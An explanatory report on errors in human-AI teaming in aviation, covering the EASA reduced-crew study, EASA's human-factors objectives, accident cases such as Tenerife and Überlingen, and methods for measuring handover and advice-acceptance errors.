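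According to Neogi and colleagues, aircraft manufacturers study crew reactions using their own internal processes, but there is no well-established consensus document on how to validate the interactions between people and machines that a safety assessment assumes. A subcommittee of the standards body SAE has started drafting reports on the subject.

### EASA's study of flying with one pilot awake

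A study for EASA examined what happens when a cockpit loses its second checker for part of a flight. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared current two-pilot flying with extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot controls the aircraft during the cruise while the other sleeps, for about two to two and a half hours at a time. Aircraft manufacturers had approached EASA about eMCO and about single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which one pilot would fly the whole trip.

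Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on published research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Their conclusion concerns eMCOs. EASA covers SiPOs, the more ambitious concept, separately in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*. The trade press sometimes confused the two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), for example, presented the result as a finding about single-pilot operations.

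The manufacturers gave the researchers no details of several systems that would support the lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The study's failure to demonstrate equal safety therefore does not prove that flying with a lone pilot is less safe. The study is better evidence of what a second pilot contributes than of how well an AI could replace one.

Cross-checking was one of the hardest functions to replace. Rutten and colleagues examined 25 scenarios and found that in ten, including a fuel leak and an engine failure, a system or procedure would have to provide or support a cross-check to keep safety equal. They thought an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks but not every decision. The pilot would have to check the rest of their own work and might repeat the same error.

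One simulator session closely resembled the diversion example. A lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision using FORDEC, a method in which crews consider the facts, options, risks and benefits, then decide, act and check the result. A single case cannot show how often such errors occur. But the returning pilot had taken no part in the first choice, so the check was more independent than one by an AI that had suggested the airport would have been.

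The second pilot also watches the first. In an older simulation study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A colleague can notice sweating or an odd input and ask a question. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. Software that looks for illogical inputs would have few inputs to check during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for long periods.

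Fatigue can weaken cross-checking. In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A sleeping pilot cannot catch anything the AI misses, however reliable that pilot is when awake.

The resting pilot also cannot take over at once. Grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, and crews said they found it hard to come together as a team after an interrupted rest. However, crews in the experiments handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments also had few participants.

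### How pilots and manufacturers responded

Pilot unions welcomed the result. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) as calling the study a "clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict". FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association also considered the idea stalled for now.

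The European Cockpit Association had opposed both concepts before the results came out. It argued that eMCO was meant to stretch the limits on pilots' flying hours by giving them longer rests on board. Rutten and colleagues found no sign of plans to change those limits and did not expect eMCO to bring economic benefits without such a change.

On 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every passenger flight deck, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Jason Ambrosi, president of the US-based Air Line Pilots Association, argued that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload when things go wrong and can take over from each other.

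The unions have jobs to protect, but the study supports each part of that argument. Skitka's experiment with pairs is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the first part. Two pilots who trust the same AI may check each other well and still both miss its error.

The manufacturers' position is less well documented. They had told the researchers that existing automation, together with new systems, procedures and training, could let one pilot rest during the cruise, and that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot who stayed awake. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. It also linked EASA's pause to strong union opposition, whereas EASA attributed the pause to the findings.

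EASA described the outcome as "aligned with expectations". It now wants proof that new "Smart Cockpit" technology improves safety in normal two-pilot operations before it considers smaller crews, though its 2026 safety plan lists the smart cockpit task as on hold. Experience with two pilots could show how often an AI catches errors that both of them miss, but it would be weaker evidence of how carefully a tired pilot, alone at night, would check an assistant that is almost always right.

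## Misunderstanding, mismatched views and disputed authority

A pilot who catches an AI assistant's mistake still has to communicate the correction. If the system misinterprets it, the pilot and the system continue with different views of the flight and may soon choose different actions. EASA lists these three problems separately, but one often leads to the next.

The same sequence of failures has occurred in human teams. On 27 March 1977, in fog at Tenerife, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began to take off without clearance. The first officer radioed that they were "now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the aircraft was waiting at the start of the runway. The controller answered "OK" and, after a pause, told the crew to stand by. The crew of a Pan Am 747 was reporting at the same moment that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM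 crew heard "OK" followed by a squeal. Seconds later, the KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was, and the flight engineer did not press the point. The aircraft collided, and 583 people died.

### Two ways a message can fail

EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, in which the listener does not recover the literal meaning of a message, from misinterpretation, in which the listener fills in what the speaker left out, but not as the speaker intended. At Tenerife the squeal caused a misunderstanding because it masked the instruction to stand by. The controller misinterpreted the first officer's message. The controller heard the words, but they did not make clear whether the aircraft was moving, and the controller filled in the missing information incorrectly.

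The two failures need different remedies. Repeating "stand by" could have saved the KLM crew, but the controller would probably still have misunderstood "now at take-off" if the crew had repeated it.

Three of EASA's objectives cover these failures when the system uses natural speech:

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Example in a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| HF-11 | Notify users that they may have misunderstood | The system announces runway 28 left. The pilot, distracted by the cabin crew, hears only "28" and selects 28 right. The system detects the wrong input and asks about it. |
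| HF-12 | Identify a possible misinterpretation from what users say or do | The system reports that Dublin is "available", meaning the runway. The pilot takes this to include the hospital and deletes "find a hospital" from the shared task list. The system asks why. |
| HF-13 | Resolve a confirmed case of either | The system repeats the message with stress on the missed part, adds context, asks a question or moves the information to a display. |

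EASA does not fully separate the two terms. Under HF-12, it describes misinterpretation as understanding something incorrectly or inaccurately, which could also cover the misheard runway.

All three objectives concern a user who misreads the system. Cases where the system misreads the user fall mainly under HF-10, under which the system should acknowledge the user's intentions. EASA adds that the user should be able to detect a wrong interpretation easily. For example, if a pilot rules out Shannon and the speech recogniser catches only the airport's name, the pilot has to notice the mistake. An acknowledgement helps only if it states what the system understood, such as "routing to Shannon", because a reply of "understood" would hide the error.

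Under HF-11 and HF-12, the system is meant to recognise an inappropriate response, but it can assess the response only against the information it has. If a pilot turns away from the recommended airport because a controller has just said that it is closing, a system without that information could classify the turn as a misinterpretation, although the pilot is right. It is therefore safer for the system to ask what the pilot intends, which is one of EASA's suggestions, than to announce that the pilot has made an error.

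### Free speech or fixed phraseology

After Tenerife, aviation authorities restricted the word "take-off" on the radio to giving or cancelling a take-off clearance. In other messages, pilots and controllers say "departure", so controllers no longer have to interpret an ambiguous use of "take-off", as the Tenerife controller did.

EASA offers designers a similar choice between natural and procedural spoken language. Natural language requires no special syntax and lets either side ask for clarification, but it leaves more room for misinterpretation. In procedural language, each message contains a parameter, its value and, if necessary, a qualifier, and has a set form of acknowledgement. A pilot using natural language might say, "Let's get down to ten or so before the weather." The procedural version would be something like "altitude, ten thousand feet, maximum", which the system would read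 back.

A fixed vocabulary requires pilots to remember the commands and the syntax, perhaps during an emergency. It can also fail when people do not use the expected word. In January 1990, the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told controllers near New York that they were running out of fuel and asked for "priority", but they never declared an emergency. Controllers who were used to set phrases did not treat the looser ones as urgent. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 people.

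EASA wants the system to be able to use both natural and procedural language and, under HF-23, to switch from natural to procedural if the dialogue deteriorates. Yet EASA writes in its discussion of HF-21 that procedural language is "not an alternative" when noise or a stressed voice is degrading the exchange. Both statements can be right, because fixed phrases help when the words are heard but ambiguous. If engine noise drowns out the words, it will drown out a fixed phrase too, and the system should switch to a display. To choose correctly, the system would have to identify why the dialogue is failing, but EASA asks it only to assess how well the dialogue is going (HF-22).

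More capable language models should correctly infer more of what a pilot leaves unsaid. They still cannot supply a fact that is in neither the pilot's words nor the models' data, such as which hospital the pilot has in mind.

### What crews tell each other without words

Pilots also fill gaps by watching each other. In *Constructing Meaning from Space, Gesture, and Speech* (1997), Edwin Hutchins and Leysia Palen analysed a video of an airline crew in a simulator, in which the flight engineer explained a fuel leak to the two pilots while pointing and moving a hand across the fuel panel. They found that the explanation depended on the words, the gestures and the layout of the panel together, so a transcript of the words alone would have left out part of the meaning.

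Leon Segal, who studied crews in simulators for NASA in the 1990s, used the term "consequential communication" for information that people convey unintentionally through their actions. For example, when one pilot reaches for the flap lever, the other sees the arm move and knows what is about to happen. When an AI system changes the flap setting, there is no arm movement to see, so the designer has to replace that cue with an announcement or a signal on a display.

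These studies show how such cues work, but not how many errors they prevent. They also reveal a difficulty in EASA's guidance on gestures. Under HF-18, a system that accepts gesture commands should disregard unintentional gestures, including the spontaneous ones that accompany speech. This is sensible for commands, since gesturing while talking should not start a descent. But the flight engineer's gestures over the fuel panel were of this type, and a system that discarded them would have missed part of the explanation.

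EASA acknowledges under HF-14 that non-verbal cues may not be available to the system in spoken exchanges, and asks designers to rely on conventions that software can follow. The system should leave room for others to speak, use the drop in tone that often marks the end of a turn, and interrupt only for something more urgent. These conventions should stop the assistant from talking over a controller, but would not help it detect that a first officer who has said "fine" looks doubtful.

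### Correct data, different views

Even if every message gets through, the pilot's view of the situation can differ from the system's. EASA calls the system's view its "situation representation". It combines the state of the aircraft, the environment and the user, and the system uses it to predict what will happen next.

Suppose thunderstorms close the destination, and at 14:00 the crew must choose between airports A and B. The aircraft has 4,600 kg of fuel and burns 40 kg a minute. It could reach A in 30 minutes and B in 50. The system's weather data show another storm 25 nautical miles from A, approaching at 30 knots, so it will arrive in 50 minutes. The pilots have not seen this. But they have heard a controller tell another crew to expect a 25-minute wait at A, on a radio channel that the system does not process. (The numbers are invented.)

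| | System's representation | Pilots' awareness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm reaches A | 14:50 | Not known | 14:50 |
| Wait at A | Not known | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Landing at A | 14:30 | 14:55 | Not before the storm |
| Landing at B | 14:50 | 14:50 | 14:50 |
| Better choice | A, by 20 minutes | B, by 5 minutes | B, clearly |

Both parties' data is correct. The pilots only slightly prefer B, and the strongest reason for it is in the system's data.

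If the pilots ask for B without explaining why, the system will calculate that their choice wastes 20 minutes and 800 kg of fuel. Under Objective HF-05, the system should identify a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one, so a system that meets this objective would argue for A. A crew that gave way would still be waiting when the storm arrived at 14:50. If B is 25 minutes away at that point, they would land there with 1,600 kg. That is only ten minutes' flying above the final reserve of 1,200 kg, the half-hour of fuel that crews plan to keep unused. If they went straight to B instead, they would land with 2,600 kg, 35 minutes above the reserve.

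One sentence about the wait would settle this disagreement, but the pilots and the system can disagree even when they have the same facts. Suppose there is also a sick passenger on board. The pilots intend to declare an emergency, skip the queue and land at A at 14:30, well ahead of the storm. The system now has the wait time but applies it to every aircraft, so it recommends B, and the two have swapped positions. Mica Endsley's model divides situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and projecting. In those terms, the first disagreement began with perception and the second with projection.

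To keep the views aligned, EASA calls in HF-03 for shared situation awareness that reflects the user's own, and for a system that can modify its view when the user asks. The user trials that EASA expects under HF-27 could reveal a gap like the one about the wait, for instance if testers question pilots partway through a simulated flight.

But alignment can go too far. Under HF-07, EASA also wants the system to detect poor decisions by the user, which it can do only if its assessment can differ from the user's. If the pilots have overlooked the storm and the system adjusts its representation to match theirs, the team loses information that only the system had. A better aim would be to make such differences visible to both the pilots and the system. For example, a display could list the facts behind each choice of airport, so that a pilot would notice that the wait was missing.

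### Who decides if they still disagree

Under HF-27, EASA lets a Level 2B system argue for its preferred outcome but gives no rule for settling the disagreement that may follow.

Other parts of Issue 02 limit how far a dispute can go. Under HF-05, the user can reject a proposal and the system must act on the rejection. EASA also calls it a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2 that the user can intervene in every decision "and/or" action. The user therefore has a veto, at least over actions, but EASA gives no procedure for disputes. It does not state how long the system may keep arguing, which plan the aircraft follows in the meantime, or whether silence counts as consent. It also does not cover cases where the captain and first officer disagree and the system's proposal matches the first officer's. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 also lets people override a Level 2 system at any moment.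 It is unconfirmed whether Issue 03 adds a procedure for disputes.

One possible rule is that the human always decides. De Vos (2026) reports in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* that two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA, have published a joint position paper in favour of human control. The rule matches authority to accountability, since the pilot already answers for the flight. But it depends on a person who is conscious, has enough time and is at least roughly right. In air traffic control, the rule may be temporary. At level 1 of the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* for European air traffic management, the human makes all decisions, but the roadmap also foresees automation that handles situations, including full decision-making, at least as well as when a human is involved.

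Under another rule, the system decides in defined emergencies. Some F-16 fighters have a conventional system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The rule suits emergencies that sensors can measure and that have one short, known response. Choosing a diversion airport is not such an emergency. If "sick passenger on board" counted as a defined emergency, the system in the first version of the example could have taken the aircraft to A and into the storm.

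Under a third rule, whoever acts first holds control until they release it. This would stop a pilot and a system from repeatedly undoing each other's changes to the radio frequency. But software will usually act before a person has finished thinking, so the rule favors the software. It also needs a way to take control from a holder who is wrong or unconscious, which again raises the question of who decides.

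### Überlingen: a controller against a collision-avoidance system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows fixed rules and is not AI. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

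Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |

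The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, even though the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Each party had an incomplete view. The display used by the controller in Zurich did not show TCAS commands, so the descent seemed to have solved the problem. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

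The BFU named the crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS command as an immediate cause, together with the controller's late reaction to the conflict. But it found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked obeying air traffic control as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional one, so the crew had some support for their manoeuvre.

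Of the three rules for assigning authority, only giving the system priority in a defined emergency would have prevented this collision, and only if both crews had followed it. A rule that the human always decides would have failed because people did decide in both cockpits, and they chose different authorities. Giving control to whoever acted first would also have failed. The controller's instruction reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the TCAS command, while the 757 received the TCAS command first, so both aircraft would have descended, as they did.

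Aviation had already had a warning in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft. Japanese investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to make clear which instruction takes priority. In November 2003, ICAO amended its procedures so that pilots follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

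This rule applies under conditions that a dispute with an AI assistant would usually lack. Sensors establish the emergency, the command is short, the two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands, and a message marks the end of the conflict. The rule is therefore a good reason to let a system prevail in the last half-minute before a collision, but it offers hardly any support for doing so in a disagreement about which airport to use.

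### Colorado: conscious pilots and a system in control

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a King Air B200 with no passengers from Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks. Garmin's conventional emergency systems, including Autoland, engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there. It was the first in-service activation of Autoland, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

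Autoland is meant for pilots who can no longer fly, but these two could. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told FlightGlobal that the pilots had "consciously elected" to leave the system in control. It cited cloud, icing, mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" way the system works. It said the pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over. The operator has an interest in defending its crew. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes a Federal Aviation Administration statement, which adds only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating.

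These accounts describe no dispute between the crew and the system. But the system's representation of the situation was wrong in one important respect, even though its data were apparently correct. The cabin pressure had fallen past the limit, and the system applied the standard explanation for this. Its automated voice broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on the airport's frequency.

The message then affected how other people understood the situation. AIN reports that the tower controller described the King Air to another pilot as an aircraft without a radio, told its crew "if you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land", and closed the airport to other traffic. Another pilot in the area had heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. The correct information had therefore been broadcast, but the tower seems to have been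 relying on the automated message. This did no harm, because the controller's precautions also suited a conscious crew. It could have mattered if the pilots had needed something else, such as a different runway.

The all-or-nothing design is a problem of task allocation as well as authority. The crew wanted the system to fly the aircraft, but they had no reason to want it to describe their condition. According to the operator, they could communicate only "within the constraints of the system", and to take back communication they would have had to take back the flying too.

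The pilots legally retained the final decision, and the operator presents leaving Autoland engaged as an exercise of that authority. In practice, the system had acted first and kept control because nobody disengaged it. A failure to intervene is a poor sign of consent, because pilots may leave the controls alone whether they agree with the system, are confused by it or are unconscious. An assistant that treats the absence of a veto as approval cannot distinguish these cases. A simple "crew conscious, system flying" button would have let this crew correct the broadcast without taking over.

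### Why controllers reject sound advice

The Colorado pilots accepted a system's wrong plan, which they could have refused. Air traffic controllers often make the opposite error and refuse workable solutions that a system proposes. A rule that gives people the last word does nothing to prevent this second error.

For *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014), Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft. Later they showed the controllers the same conflicts, disguised, with advice that seemed to come from automation. Some of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

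All the advice was workable, so safety alone cannot explain the difference. Controllers have personal styles. One might turn an aircraft behind another, while a colleague would turn the other aircraft or change its altitude. Unfamiliar advice takes longer to check, so a busy controller may find it quicker to use a familiar solution. Yet the controllers also rejected a sizeable minority of the replays, even though these were their own solutions. They may have become less consistent over time, or judged the advice more harshly because they thought it came from a machine.

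The European project MAHALO, which ran from 2020 to 2022, studied the question using machine-learning models that proposed solutions to conflicts. Its researchers tested the models in simulations with more than 30 controllers from Italy and Sweden. They varied whether the advice followed the individual controller's style, the group's average style or a calculated optimum, and how much the display showed about the reasons for the advice.

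Neither a personal match nor a fuller explanation consistently made controllers more willing to accept the advice, and individual reactions varied. This weakens the simple version of the earlier finding, that users will accept a system if it copies them. A model trained on one controller's habits may also reproduce that controller's blind spots, making it a poorer check on them.

*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) gives broader reasons why controllers have been slow to adopt such algorithms. The software may be opaque, miss constraints that matter in practice or not fit the way controllers work. Rejecting the software's advice is not an error when the software has missed a constraint. For example, the controller may know that a neighbouring sector is too busy to take the rerouted aircraft, just as the pilots in the diversion knew about the wait at A.

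One response is to show controllers which actions are safe instead of recommending one. The control centre in Maastricht introduced such a display in 2024. The controller sees which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict and chooses among the rest, so there is no single proposal to disagree with. But Zou and colleagues note that controllers who use these displays often miss the most efficient solution. Their algorithm searches the same safe options for a route with little delay. In a test on Dutch airspace, it took about three milliseconds on average, so a controller could try an alternative and see the result at once. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better or reject fewer of them.

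## How these errors can be measured

There seems to be no validated measure of HAIRM errors as a class. To validate one, researchers would have to agree on what counts as an error, show that independent observers reach similar counts, and show that crews with lower counts are safer. Under HF-27, EASA expects user trials and testing, but it names no metric, sample size or pass mark.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements for design teams. Only 11 are about teamworking, which the paper describes as possibly the area where research is most urgent. A system could meet all of them without anyone knowing how often its crews make errors. The function-allocation metrics have a similar limit because they count places where errors could arise, such as mismatches, rather than the errors themselves.

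Researchers therefore have to combine partial methods. Before a system flies, analysts can list the errors it makes possible. Simulator trials can show how often some of these errors happen, and operators can look for signs of them once the system is in service.

### Hazard analysis of a handover

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team states what should happen at each step of a process, then applies guide words such as "no", "late", "part of" and "as well as" to find ways the step could go differently. In a human-AI team, handovers are a good place to start.

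This is one row of a HAZOP, turned on its side, for the diversion in which the aircraft changed course without anyone calling the controller:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Handover | The pilots ask the system to choose an airport and take them there. |
| Intention | The system takes over everything up to landing, including the call to the controller. |
| Guide word | Part of |
| Deviation | The system takes over the choice of airport and the route, but not the call. |
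| Possible causes | The request does not mention the radio. The system's task list leaves calls to the pilots. Nobody reads back what the handover covers. |
| Consequence | The aircraft turns off its cleared route without a clearance and may come into conflict with other traffic. |
| What would reveal it | The controller may see the turn on radar. Nothing on board gives an alert, because both parties have finished the tasks on their own lists. |
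| How to test it | Give pilots the same situation in a simulator and count the runs in which the aircraft turns without a clearance. |

The guide word "no" gives another row, in which the system does not register the request and the pilots shift their attention to the cabin, believing that it has. "Late" gives a row in which the system calls the controller after starting the turn.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the accident instead of the step. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, models who controls what, and then looks for unsafe control actions and the scenarios that could lead to them (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). An action can be unsafe because nobody takes it, because someone takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. In the diversion, the action is requesting a clearance, and the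 unsafe case is turning without one.

The method suits HAIRM errors because it does not require a broken part. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method assumes accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that all worked.

Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extended STPA to combinations of actions by several controllers, human or machine. Analysts use the extension, STPA-Teaming, to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The missing call is a gap. An overlap would occur if the pilots and the system both called and named different airports. A transfer problem could arise if the air traffic controller replied just as control of the radio passed between the pilots and the system, and each left the answer to the other. Authority and responsibility are mismatched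 if the system may start the turn but the pilots are responsible for having a clearance.

Each of the eight tasks in the diversion has four possible outcomes: the pilots perform it, the system does, both do, or neither does. This gives 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Kopeikin keeps the number manageable with an algorithm that works at a more abstract level.

Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is one case study by the method's developer, and a factor identified by analysis may never occur in practice. Some do occur, however, and *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes Norwegian multi-drone missions in which observers recorded unclear roles and misaligned intent between operators and autonomous agents.

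Analysts will probably need such methods more as designs become more ambitious. Neogi and colleagues report that an MIT team examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems for features such as shared authority and authority that changes during operation. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these features, so past accidents are less useful for identifying their faults.

The more familiar bow-tie diagram may not be enough. It puts the loss of control over a hazard in the middle, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards along each line. SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), from an EU-funded project on digital assistants, describes a two-day workshop with the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The 21 participants concluded that the diagram was unsuitable for higher levels of automation, partly because it could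 not easily represent how people and machines interact. A diagram of separate safeguards would not show, for example, that a pilot checks less carefully as the AI becomes more reliable. The project lists STPA among the alternatives, although the CAA's specialists have not formally endorsed its recommendations.

The same fault can also lead to opposite errors. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The scenario is loosely based on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. One possible failure it identifies is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. After several such recommendations, the controller may start ignoring the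 assistant, even when it is right, or may accept its advice without understanding it. The analysis cannot show which is more likely, so a trial has to measure both.

### Three error rates

In simulator studies, researchers can use three rates to measure how people respond when an AI gives advice and when it gives none. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Rate | Calculation | Example |
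|---|---|---|
| Commission rate | Wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice given | 14 ÷ 40 = 35% |
| Omission rate | Events the AI did not flag and the human missed ÷ events the AI did not flag | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| Rejection of correct advice | Correct advice rejected ÷ correct advice given | 36 ÷ 360 = 10% |

The choice of denominator matters. Dividing the 14 errors of commission by all 400 pieces of advice would give a rate of 3.5%, but that rate would fall whenever the AI became more accurate, even if the pilots checked its advice no better than before.

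The omission rate also needs a comparison group that works without the AI, like the students without an automated aid in Skitka's main experiment. Otherwise, researchers could blame the team for missing events that people often miss anyway.

The commission rate is also not enough on its own, because a pilot who rejects all advice has a commission rate of zero. Suppose pilot A accepts 90% of correct advice and 35% of wrong advice, while pilot B accepts 70% of correct advice and 15% of wrong advice. Pilot B accepts less than half as much wrong advice as pilot A, but this may be because pilot B is more sceptical of all advice.

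In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice. It is calculated by converting the person's acceptance rate for each kind of advice into a z-score, which is a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, and subtracting the score for wrong advice from the score for correct advice.

- Pilot A: 1.28 − (−0.39) = 1.67
- Pilot B: 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56

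Pilot B is therefore slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Training every pilot A to perform like pilot B would cut the rate of commission errors by more than half without improving anyone's checking.

These rates also mix HAIRM errors with others. A pilot who skips an assigned check and a pilot who does the check but misjudges the result both add to the commission rate. To separate these errors, researchers have to record who was assigned the check and whether that person did it, for instance by tracking the pilot's eye movements or logging which pages the pilot opened.

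Researchers also have to decide before a trial what counts as wrong advice. An airport can look like the best choice from the system's data but be a poor one given what the pilots heard on the radio. If the trial is meant to assess the team, it makes sense to judge the advice against all the information its members had.

### Asking the pilot and the system the same questions

An error rate shows that something went wrong, but often not what the pilot believed or what information the AI system was using at the time. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures the pilot's understanding by stopping the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the displays and asking the pilot about the situation. Researchers usually compare the answers with the facts. To find a mismatch in a human-AI team, they can also compare the answers with the system's data.

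Here are five invented questions from one stop during the diversion:

| Question | Correct answer | Pilot | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the aircraft going? | Shannon | Shannon | Shannon |
| Is the runway wet or dry? | Wet | Dry | Wet |
| What does the passenger need? | A cardiac unit | A cardiac unit | Any hospital |
| Who calls the controller? | The pilot | The system | The pilot |
| Is the planned taxiway open? | No | Yes | Yes |

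The pilot gets two answers right and the system gets three. They agree on two questions, but both are wrong about one of these, the taxiway. A test that measured only the match EASA asks for under HF-27 would count the taxiway as a success, so a safer test would also compare both parties' answers with the facts.

The question about the controller is the most useful one for HAIRM errors because researchers learn from it that the pilot is about to omit a call that the allocation pattern assigns to the pilot. At several points in every run, they could ask who has each task and report the share of wrong answers. Such mistakes are probably much more common than the accidents they could contribute to, so a trial of ordinary size could measure them.

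The questions can affect the results, because a pilot who has just had to say who calls the controller is less likely to forget the call when the simulation resumes. Researchers can reduce this problem by ending some runs after the questions, or by asking over the radio while the flight continues, though a busy pilot may then answer late or not at all.

SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) suggests a related comparison, between pilots' assessments of their own approaches and the predictions of a cockpit tool that predicts unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if, for instance, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. The comparison is meant to improve the tool's model, but it would also show where pilots and the system assess the flight differently.

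### Separating the interface from the division of work

Suppose researchers use a simulator to test whether crews catch a slow fuel leak, and vary the display and the division of work separately. They test two fuel pages, an old one with the figures in small text and a new, clearer one. They also test two task allocations, an old one in which nobody is assigned the fuel check and a new one that assigns it to a named pilot. They run each of the four combinations 200 times and count an error whenever the team misses the leak.

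| | Old allocation | New allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Old fuel page | 24 errors (12%) | 10 errors (5%) |
| New fuel page | 18 errors (9%) | 4 errors (2%) |

In this invented cockpit, the new page lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points, from 12% to 9% under the old allocation and from 5% to 2% under the new one. The new allocation lowers it by 7 points with either page, so the division of work affects the error rate more than the display does. Together the two changes lower it by 10 points, the sum of their separate effects.

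An interaction would mean that the effect of one change depends on the other. The next table keeps the first and last cells the same and varies the middle two. The effects are averages, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Old page, old allocation | New page only | New allocation only | Both new | Page effect | Allocation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 24 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
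| Either change is enough | 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only both together help | 24 | 24 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The last two patterns have identical average effects but call for different decisions. If either change is enough, the manufacturer can choose the cheaper one. If both are needed, as when an alert is illegible and nobody has the job of reading it, a manufacturer that makes only one change wastes its money. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the page's effect under each allocation before averaging.

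The experiment's estimates are also imprecise. If all the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points for each average effect. The allocation effect is therefore probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points, but the page effect could be anything from a slight increase in errors to a drop of 6.5 points. The researchers would need about 550 runs per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a true page effect of 3 points. The margin for the interaction is about 7 points, so they could recognise either of the extreme patterns but might miss a milder one. All these margins will probably be wider if each crew flies several runs, because the runs are then not fully independent.

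### How little an error-free trial proves

Suppose a later version of the system produces no errors in 300 runs. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial gives good evidence that the rate is below roughly 1%, but not that it is much lower. An airline whose crews made 1,000 such handovers a day could still see up to ten errors a day.

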